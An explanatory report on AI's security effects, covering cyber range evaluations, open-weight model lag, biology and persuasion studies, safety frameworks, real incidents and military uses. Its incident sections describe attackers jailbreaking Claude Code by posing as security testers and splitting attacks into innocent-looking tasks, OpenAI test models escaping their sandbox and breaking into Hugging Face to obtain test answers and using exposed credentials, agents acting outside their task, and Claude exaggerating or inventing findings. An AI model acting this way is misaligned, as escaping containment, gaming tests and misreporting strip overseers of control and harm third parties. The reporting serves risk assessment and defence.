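The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and use a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets them at four levels, and the hardest, expert level, usually requires at least ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

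A real attack combines dozens of such steps across many machines, and a model that is good at each step may still fail to complete the whole attack. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks and defences. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal protected data, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so a model that completes only part of the attack gets a partial score.

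In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If attempts were independent, an attacker with this success rate would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But The Last Ones was an easy target. It had no defenders and few defensive tools, its builders had left a route for the agent to find, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

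AISI soon tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck alone could explain the rise from three. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

By then AISI's shorter tasks were also becoming too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking, using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but nobody could tell by how much, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed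 all six every time.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many good defensive practices and, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, without human help.

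| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
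| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra also made a twelfth attempt, which an unrelated fault cut short. Twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if its true success rate on this range were below about 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no successes, came out in July, so the change to near-certain success took only a few months. AISI says that Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompting.

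The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. At that model's median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 successful attacks on networks like this one.

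AISI was most struck that the models got in by forming hypotheses about the systems, running experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. It had seen none of this in its ranges before. This matters for the argument about early effects because a model that only repeats known attacks is much less useful against an organisation that has already defended against them.

### What the simulation left out

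AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public can get them to do. The range had automatic protection but no security team watching it, so the test can't show whether either model would avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage in a live network.

Several other conditions helped the models. A configuration mistake gave them more initial access than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the network would, so the result is better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the systems lacked the latest security updates and that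 some of Windows' own protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation.

Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access and no person to steer them, and a small network offers fewer ways in than a large company's network, which has cloud services, forgotten machines and staff who can be fooled. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' skill, but they could succeed less often against real companies because the test had no defenders.

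Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent five months building the range, not attacking it. Some coverage had compared those five months with the five hours a model took to solve it. AISI's figures don't compare the models with human attackers, so they can't show whether a skilled team would have been faster.

Results from real software are less one-sided. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives success rates of 14% for Sol and 63% for Astra on "Easy" challenges, 15% and 30% on "Medium", and 17% and 39% on "Hard". Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. Since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, the difficulty labels are probably rough or the number of challenges small. Astra's improvement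 over Sol is still large, but these scores are far below a perfect record on one range.

### Hacking and freelance work

GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, but it matched professionals on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The argument for early effects depends on this kind of uneven ability. A model can compromise a fairly well-defended network and still fail at most commissioned animations, floor plans and product designs.

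The two numbers exaggerate the contrast, though, because Zero Energy is a single target and the index averages 240 varied projects. If Zero Energy had contained one obstacle that Astra couldn't pass, the score would have been zero. Irregular's challenges are a fairer comparison because they are varied too, and Astra's lead over its freelance score is much smaller on them. The scoring also differs. An agent in a cyber range can fail a hundred times within one run and still succeed, because it can tell when an attack has worked. A freelance client sees only the finished product, and the agent has to guess whether the client will like it.

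However, real attackers can also keep trying, so a 39% success rate on hard targets would be very good for them, even though it would be poor for an employee.

The comparison supports the claim that an important ability has arrived before general human-level performance, at least for anyone who defines that level by the work AI can do. Brockman, who thinks AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra, could reply that this ability and AGI arrived at the same time. But Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones five months earlier, and nobody would now call that model AGI based on its freelance work.

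### What the NCSC concluded

The NCSC responded on the day of AISI's announcement with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It called the result a significant step up but warned that it does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. It adds that the victims could probably detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if someone responds in time.

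The NCSC also thinks that any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. It wants organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online, and to install security updates on the rest within hours instead of days. This is a demanding standard for a small organisation because of the security staff costs Lohn describes.

A model that hacks well in tests won't necessarily cause a wave of attacks. Epoch AI notes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, but its release led to no catastrophe. One possible reason is that companies restrict what their models will do. OpenAI says that in its tests Astra refuses 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could rephrase a refused request ten times, and each version had an independent 8.5% chance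 of getting through, at least one would get through 59% of the time. But a long attack needs many such requests to get through, and OpenAI can watch for suspicious accounts and restrict them. It also reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security specialists.

### The lag of open-weight models

These protections depend on the company keeping control of its model. An open-weight model's developer has published its parameters, so anyone can download it, change it and run it in private. Users can strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor them, ban them or take the model back. So when a company-controlled model gains a new ability, defenders have roughly until open-weight models catch up to prepare for its unrestricted use.

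AISI measures this lag by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The first three rows of the table come from that analysis and the last from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which followed in December:

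| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

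Open models lagged further behind closed ones on The Last Ones, a cyber range, than on short tasks, perhaps because they are worse at keeping a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and did not lead the field at the time. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few of them.

In July AISI warned that its estimate might not hold, because the closed models of spring 2026 had made unusually large jumps and nobody knew whether open models could follow. In a joint British and American test that month, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 set a new record for open-weight models but trailed the leading American ones by a wide margin, The Decoder reported. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The December result largely removes the doubt that open models could follow, because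 Moonshot's next model matched one released after the spring jumps. Neither that newer Moonshot model nor Claude Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range.

If the length of hacking tasks that AI models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, an open model 4 months behind the leader can manage tasks about 55% as long, and one 7 months behind about 35% as long. Open models can therefore become much more dangerous without ever catching up. If the same lag is counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September, an open model of similar skill would arrive between January and April 2027. The NCSC more cautiously expects one at some point during 2027.

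Attackers also have a financial reason to switch. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its ranges cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At about a dollar a run, an attacker can try even a weak model on many targets. Defenders can use the same cheap models to check their own systems, but someone still has to fix what the models find. These figures fit Danzig's description of a "significant but perishable" advantage. The country or company with the best closed model has perhaps half a year to use that advantage for repairs.

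### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Researchers can have an AI system attack a simulated network, but they can't run a biological attack on a computer in the same way. They therefore test the parts of a biological attack separately, and the results depend a lot on whether the part involves text or laboratory work.

Models outperform specialists on written tests. AISI has found that they do better than people with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, contains questions about practical problems in virology laboratories that are hard to answer by searching the web. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 44%.

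AI also helps beginners with computer-based biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval, 2.6 to 6.9). They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices could have gotten more out of them.

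Studies of planning show the same trend. In a RAND exercise that Mouton, Lucas and Guest published in 2024, small teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with the help of a language model. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists and 50 students on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. By May 2025 the effect was clearer. When Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small and Anthropic was judging its own product, though a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this skill.

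The best test of laboratory work found much less benefit from AI. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. The novices then did laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus, and researchers who did not know which group each person belonged to assessed the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

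So few people finished the whole sequence of tasks that the trial could have detected only an enormous effect on finishing it. The results on individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When the tasks are pooled, the estimate is that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and the trial is good evidence against a fourfold gain like the one on paper.

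The gap between written and laboratory results fits Toner's point about physical work. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but it doesn't detect a slightly inaccurate pipette or a skipped step, and a novice may not know which details to mention. Better models could narrow this gap by asking the right questions or by watching through a camera. The models in the trial are now about a year and a half old, and repeating a summer of laboratory work for each new model is slow.

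People with years of laboratory experience may be a greater concern than novices, because they already have the manual skills and may lack only the specialised knowledge that models now supply. A trial with beginners can't measure how much AI helps experienced workers. The biology tests therefore establish that AI gives people better knowledge and plans, but not that it lets many more people make a weapon.

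### Persuasion

AISI took part in the largest study of AI persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and a control group gave the same ratings without any attempt to persuade them.

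A short chat with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model, and a chat with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added little. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and changing the instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give the person a lot of facts and evidence.

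Many of the models' factual claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The paper doesn't show that the false claims made the models more persuasive. A model that has to make dozens of claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones.

Extra training also made small open models much more persuasive, so a campaign or a hostile state wouldn't need the best closed model. In hacking, the leading models had a clear advantage on the hardest tests, so the lag of open-weight models gives defenders more protection there than it does against persuasion.

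For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around real elections in three countries, in which people talked to a model that argued for one of the leading candidates. In the United States, 2,306 people took part before the 2024 election. A model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier research. A model supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where voters may have had less fixed views, the shift among voters who opposed the model's candidate was about 10 points.

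In all these experiments, people had agreed to have a political conversation, usually for pay. Most voters will not talk politics with a campaign's chatbot. If 2% of voters did, and each moved by 10 points on average, the average across all voters would move by 0.2 points. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) took this low uptake into account. It found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them, and estimated the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $74, against $100 for ordinary campaigning. That saving would be useful but not dramatic, and the ordinary methods were still easier to use on a large scale.

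More people could be exposed to AI persuasion if they routinely ask a general assistant about politics, because the company behind it would already have an audience. But competing campaigns would use the same tools and partly cancel each other out, an effect that one-sided experiments don't measure. The tests show that AI systems well short of any definition of AGI can change people's minds, but they are weaker evidence that AI could change an election than cyber range tests are that it could carry out a real break-in.

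### Why safety frameworks name particular abilities

AI companies' safety frameworks are policies that set out which results should trigger stronger protections, mostly by setting thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its top level for cybersecurity, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

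A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions to be rated Critical, and neither requires unrelated abilities such as writing a novel or managing a shop. Zero Energy is directly relevant to the second condition, and AISI says that its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. The evidence from outside testers for the first condition is weaker, because GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges on real systems.

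A threshold for AGI would depend on a disputed definition, and models could become dangerous before reaching it. It also wouldn't show which protections a model needs. A model that is good at hacking calls for measures such as vetting security researchers and warning software makers, while one that knows too much virology calls for filtering biological questions. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, which was nowhere near human level across most tasks, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

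Companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the dangerous abilities they track. OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025 and said it would address the problem through other policies. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both decisions are consistent with the experiments. A model can shift opinions by a few points, but nobody has found a clear level at which that becomes a catastrophe. Such a level is easier to imagine for a virus or an attack on a power grid.

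A list can also miss a danger that nobody thought to include, or one that arises when several moderate abilities combine. Each threshold is also only as reliable as its tests. A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. In AISI's work, GPT-5.6 Sol might have passed Zero Energy with a bigger budget. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of earlier runs, agents with internet access acted against real systems outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and did not resume most of its work until the autumn. Testers can keep agents offline, as they did for Zero Energy, but they then learn less about how the agents would behave on the real internet.

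## Security effects outside the laboratory

AI has already played a part in real break-ins, emergency repairs and wars. Most detailed accounts come from companies or governments that are involved and have an interest in how the events are seen.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

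People chose the targets and built a system that split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did most of the hands-on work. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the main decisions, such as whether to go ahead with an attack and which data to take.

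Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. An operator who spent ten minutes on each four-hour attack could in theory supervise 24 at once, which would greatly ease the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer considers the tightest limit on cyber operations. The real number was probably lower because people had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

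Outside security researchers doubted parts of this account. Goodin (2025), in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, quoted some who found it hard to believe that attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else. In its report, Anthropic named no victims, didn't explain how it traced the group to China, and gave no technical details that other organisations could use to search their own networks for the same intruders. It based the 80% to 90% figure on the pace and volume of requests but didn't show the calculation. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which had given the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second instead of several.

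AI's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it contributed, since a person who picks the right target and spots a false result may contribute more than thousands of automated scans. The campaign is fairly good evidence that AI can do most of the manual work in a real intrusion, but weak evidence of a large effect on security, because most of the attacks seem to have failed and a skilled human team might have done as well with the same standard tools.

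### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The next well-documented case began with a safety test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026 that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased prototype on a hacking benchmark, with the models' usual refusals reduced. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown software flaw there and used it to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into it to get them. People had set up the test and told the models to look for ways to exploit software, but by OpenAI's account the models chose Hugging Face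 themselves.

The reported harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no evidence that public models had been tampered with. The company was still checking whether any customer data had been affected. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

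AI helped the defenders too. An AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, and other AI agents reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The spread of open-weight models also gives attackers unrestricted tools.

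This attack is stronger evidence than the espionage campaign, because OpenAI, whose models carried it out, and Hugging Face, the target, both published accounts, and the accounts agree. It also partly answers the objection that AISI's cyber ranges have no defenders, since the models broke into Hugging Face despite its security team, which then caught them. A member of the public could not have done the same with OpenAI's ordinary products, because those have safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test.

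Better supervision might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and escaping from their test environments.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, AI helped set off a worldwide emergency that did less damage than many people feared. Researchers had found two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in.

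| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw, but nobody knows how to exploit it |
| July 30, 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI separately report the flaw, and Calif shows that attackers could exploit it |
| October 17 | First known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| October 20 | Details leak |
| October 21 | The PHP project releases fixes |

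AI's main contribution was to show how dangerous a known problem was. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team had considered several fixes since 2024, but the work repeatedly stalled because each fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software, and the team needed a consensus. The reports in August made the fix the top priority. Calif reported a serious attack 12 days after starting its audit, and the PHP project released a fix 71 days later.

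Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by October 26 one Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries to exploit the flaws. The only confirmed successes were on decoy servers, which a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack.

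Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the lack of reported mass attacks partly to secrecy. The largest hosting companies received the fixes before the public announcement, and the details mostly stayed secret until the last days. He also thinks everyone was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. His article came out on October 30. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) appeared five days later, with a headline describing an attack that combined the flaws and "ravages servers", so the lack of reported mass attacks is well supported only for October. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

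OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The dates fit this claim, since the first known attempts to exploit them came 67 days after the August reports. But those attempts came four days before the fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), so some attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. A careful attacker might also have used the flaws earlier without anyone noticing.

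### The race between attack and repair

The PHP case fits the National Academies' point that AI speeds up finding flaws more than repairing them. For example, AI can do almost nothing to persuade the owner of a forgotten server to install a fix.

A fix can even help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Suppose all servers are open to attack when a fix comes out. The table gives the share still open when attackers have a working attack, using invented rates of repair:

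| How servers get the fix | Attack ready after 14 days | Attack ready after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining servers each week | 25% | 91% |
| Half of the remaining servers each day | under 0.01% | 50% |
| Half never get it, the rest as in the first row | 63% | 95% |
| Half never get it, the rest as in the second row | 50% | 75% |

If AI cuts the time to build an attack from two weeks to a day, even very fast repairs leave many servers exposed. The last two rows may be more realistic. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get a fix, partly because the PHP project no longer updates old versions.

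Defenders therefore have the advantage when they find the flaw first, keep it secret, and can repair most machines through a few large companies before announcing it. Many of these conditions held for the PHP flaws. Defenders also benefit when a flaw is hard to exploit, as these were. Attackers have the advantage when the details become public before a fix exists, as happened with another serious PHP flaw two days after the October release. According to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026), the project was still preparing the fix on November 19, almost four weeks later.

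Keeping a flaw secret may also protect defenders for less time than it used to. Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it 13 days later. If several teams with good AI can find the same flaw within two weeks, attackers with similar models may find it too. This evidence is imperfect, since Calif's audit was part of an OpenAI programme and the teams may have used similar tools and looked in the same places.

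Repairs also depend on people who are already overworked. Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. Their time limits how quickly flaws are fixed, so giving more researchers better AI for finding flaws could slow the team down unless somebody also pays for more people to write fixes.

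In the long run, defenders might gain more, because a flaw they remove everywhere is gone for good. The PHP emergency has already substantially affected the work of cyber defence, but it doesn't show whether AI has made websites safer or less safe overall.

### Drone guidance in Ukraine

Military AI can be very narrow. In Ukraine, some small attack drones carry software that takes over for the last part of the flight. A human pilot selects the target, and the software keeps the drone on course even if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. To do this, the software only needs to interpret the picture from the drone's camera.

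Bondar (2025) says in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies) that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An army needs 5 to 10 drones per hit on average at the lower rates and fewer than 1.5 at the higher ones. That would be a very large gain from one narrow ability. But the figures don't come from a controlled comparison, and units may save guided drones for targets that suit them. Makers that want to sell drones and governments that want to attract support also have reasons to quote their best results.

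AI-guided drones were also a small part of the total when Bondar wrote. In 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted drones that year, so the kits would have equipped less than 1% of them. The true share is higher because other companies also supply guidance.

Cheap drones have greatly changed the fighting in Ukraine, but people piloted most of them, so AI is not responsible for the whole change. The documented effect of AI guidance is to make some drones more useful under jamming, and how much this has affected the war as a whole is uncertain.

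### AI that proposes targets

Other military systems search through images and records, then suggest targets to people. The best-known American one is Maven, which began as a Pentagon project to analyse drone video. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how an American army corps used it in exercises. About 20 people did as much targeting work as more than 2,000 had done during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is rough, because an exercise is easier than a war and many other tools had improved in two decades.

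The United States has also used Maven in combat. Manson (2024), in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, reported that it helped identify targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria on February 2, 2024. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow. Current systems may do better. An army might still use a system that is less accurate than its soldiers because it can look at far more pictures.

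The most disputed case is Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told +972 Magazine that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants (Abraham 2024, *'Lavender'*). They said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

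The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to check independently that each target was lawful. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the records. Even if the officers were right, commanders decided how much checking to require and how many civilian deaths to accept, and those decisions may have mattered more than the software. Lavender could not have caused deaths on this scale if the rules had required a thorough check of every name. But 20-second checks would have been less useful to an army that had no quick way to produce names.

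These systems support the claim that AI can greatly affect one part of military work, producing targets, long before AGI. They do not show whether having more targets helps to win a war.

### Acting on AI that doesn't exist yet

States can also respond to AI that they expect to be developed. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, citing their use in weapons and military decision-making, among other things. The restrictions affected relations between the two countries immediately, although most of the AI that worried American officials did not exist yet.

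A state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act while it still can. It might spy on a rival's AI companies, sabotage their data centres or, in the worst case, attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that major powers would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating the world through AI, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This deterrence depends on states being able to track their rivals' progress. If they can't, one might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

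*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers when the danger would be greatest. It could be before AGI arrives, while rivals can see a lead growing and still have time to stop it. The greatest danger could also come if AGI arrives quickly, because governments would have little time to agree on rules or even to work out what had happened.

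The two dangers partly trade off. A sudden breakthrough gives rivals less warning, and so less chance to attack preventively, but it also gives everyone less time to adapt. A slow approach gives more time for both diplomacy and sabotage. The first danger exists even if AGI never arrives, because a government that wrongly expects it can still start a crisis. Like the spending on data centres, such a crisis would result from expectations about AI and wouldn't be evidence of what current systems can do.

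### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

Even a narrow AI system could weaken nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers deter one another partly because each can hide some of its weapons, on submarines or mobile trucks, and fire back after a surprise attack. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that better sensors, more accurate weapons and faster data processing were making these forces easier to find and destroy. AI could help locate them by picking out a missile truck among millions of satellite images.

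Geist and Lohn (2018) pointed out in RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that such a system could be dangerous even if it didn't work well. A country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike might put them on higher alert, build more of them or plan to fire at the first warning. All of these make an accidental war more likely.

The main reply is that launchers can become easier to find and still be too dangerous to attack. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one. On average ten survive, and the chance of destroying them all is about 0.003%. That chance rises to 37% if the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and to 90% at 99.9%. An attacker would therefore need almost perfect information, and would have to trust it enough to risk its own cities. However,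 the launchers' fates might not be independent, because one breakthrough in tracking could expose many of them at once, or one trick could hide them all.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) make a similar case in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*. They think AI is unlikely to overcome the physical difficulty of tracking submarines and mobile launchers, and that the side being tracked can respond with decoys, jamming and more weapons. Geist goes further in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that AI may help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches, because AI can also produce convincing deception.

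The replies are persuasive on whether a state could safely launch a first strike, but less persuasive on whether states would become more afraid. Deterrence could keep both sides from attacking even as they become more nervous and quicker to fire. No public evidence shows that AI has made it possible to find any major nuclear force, so this remains an argument about what a narrow system could do.

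### What case reports leave out

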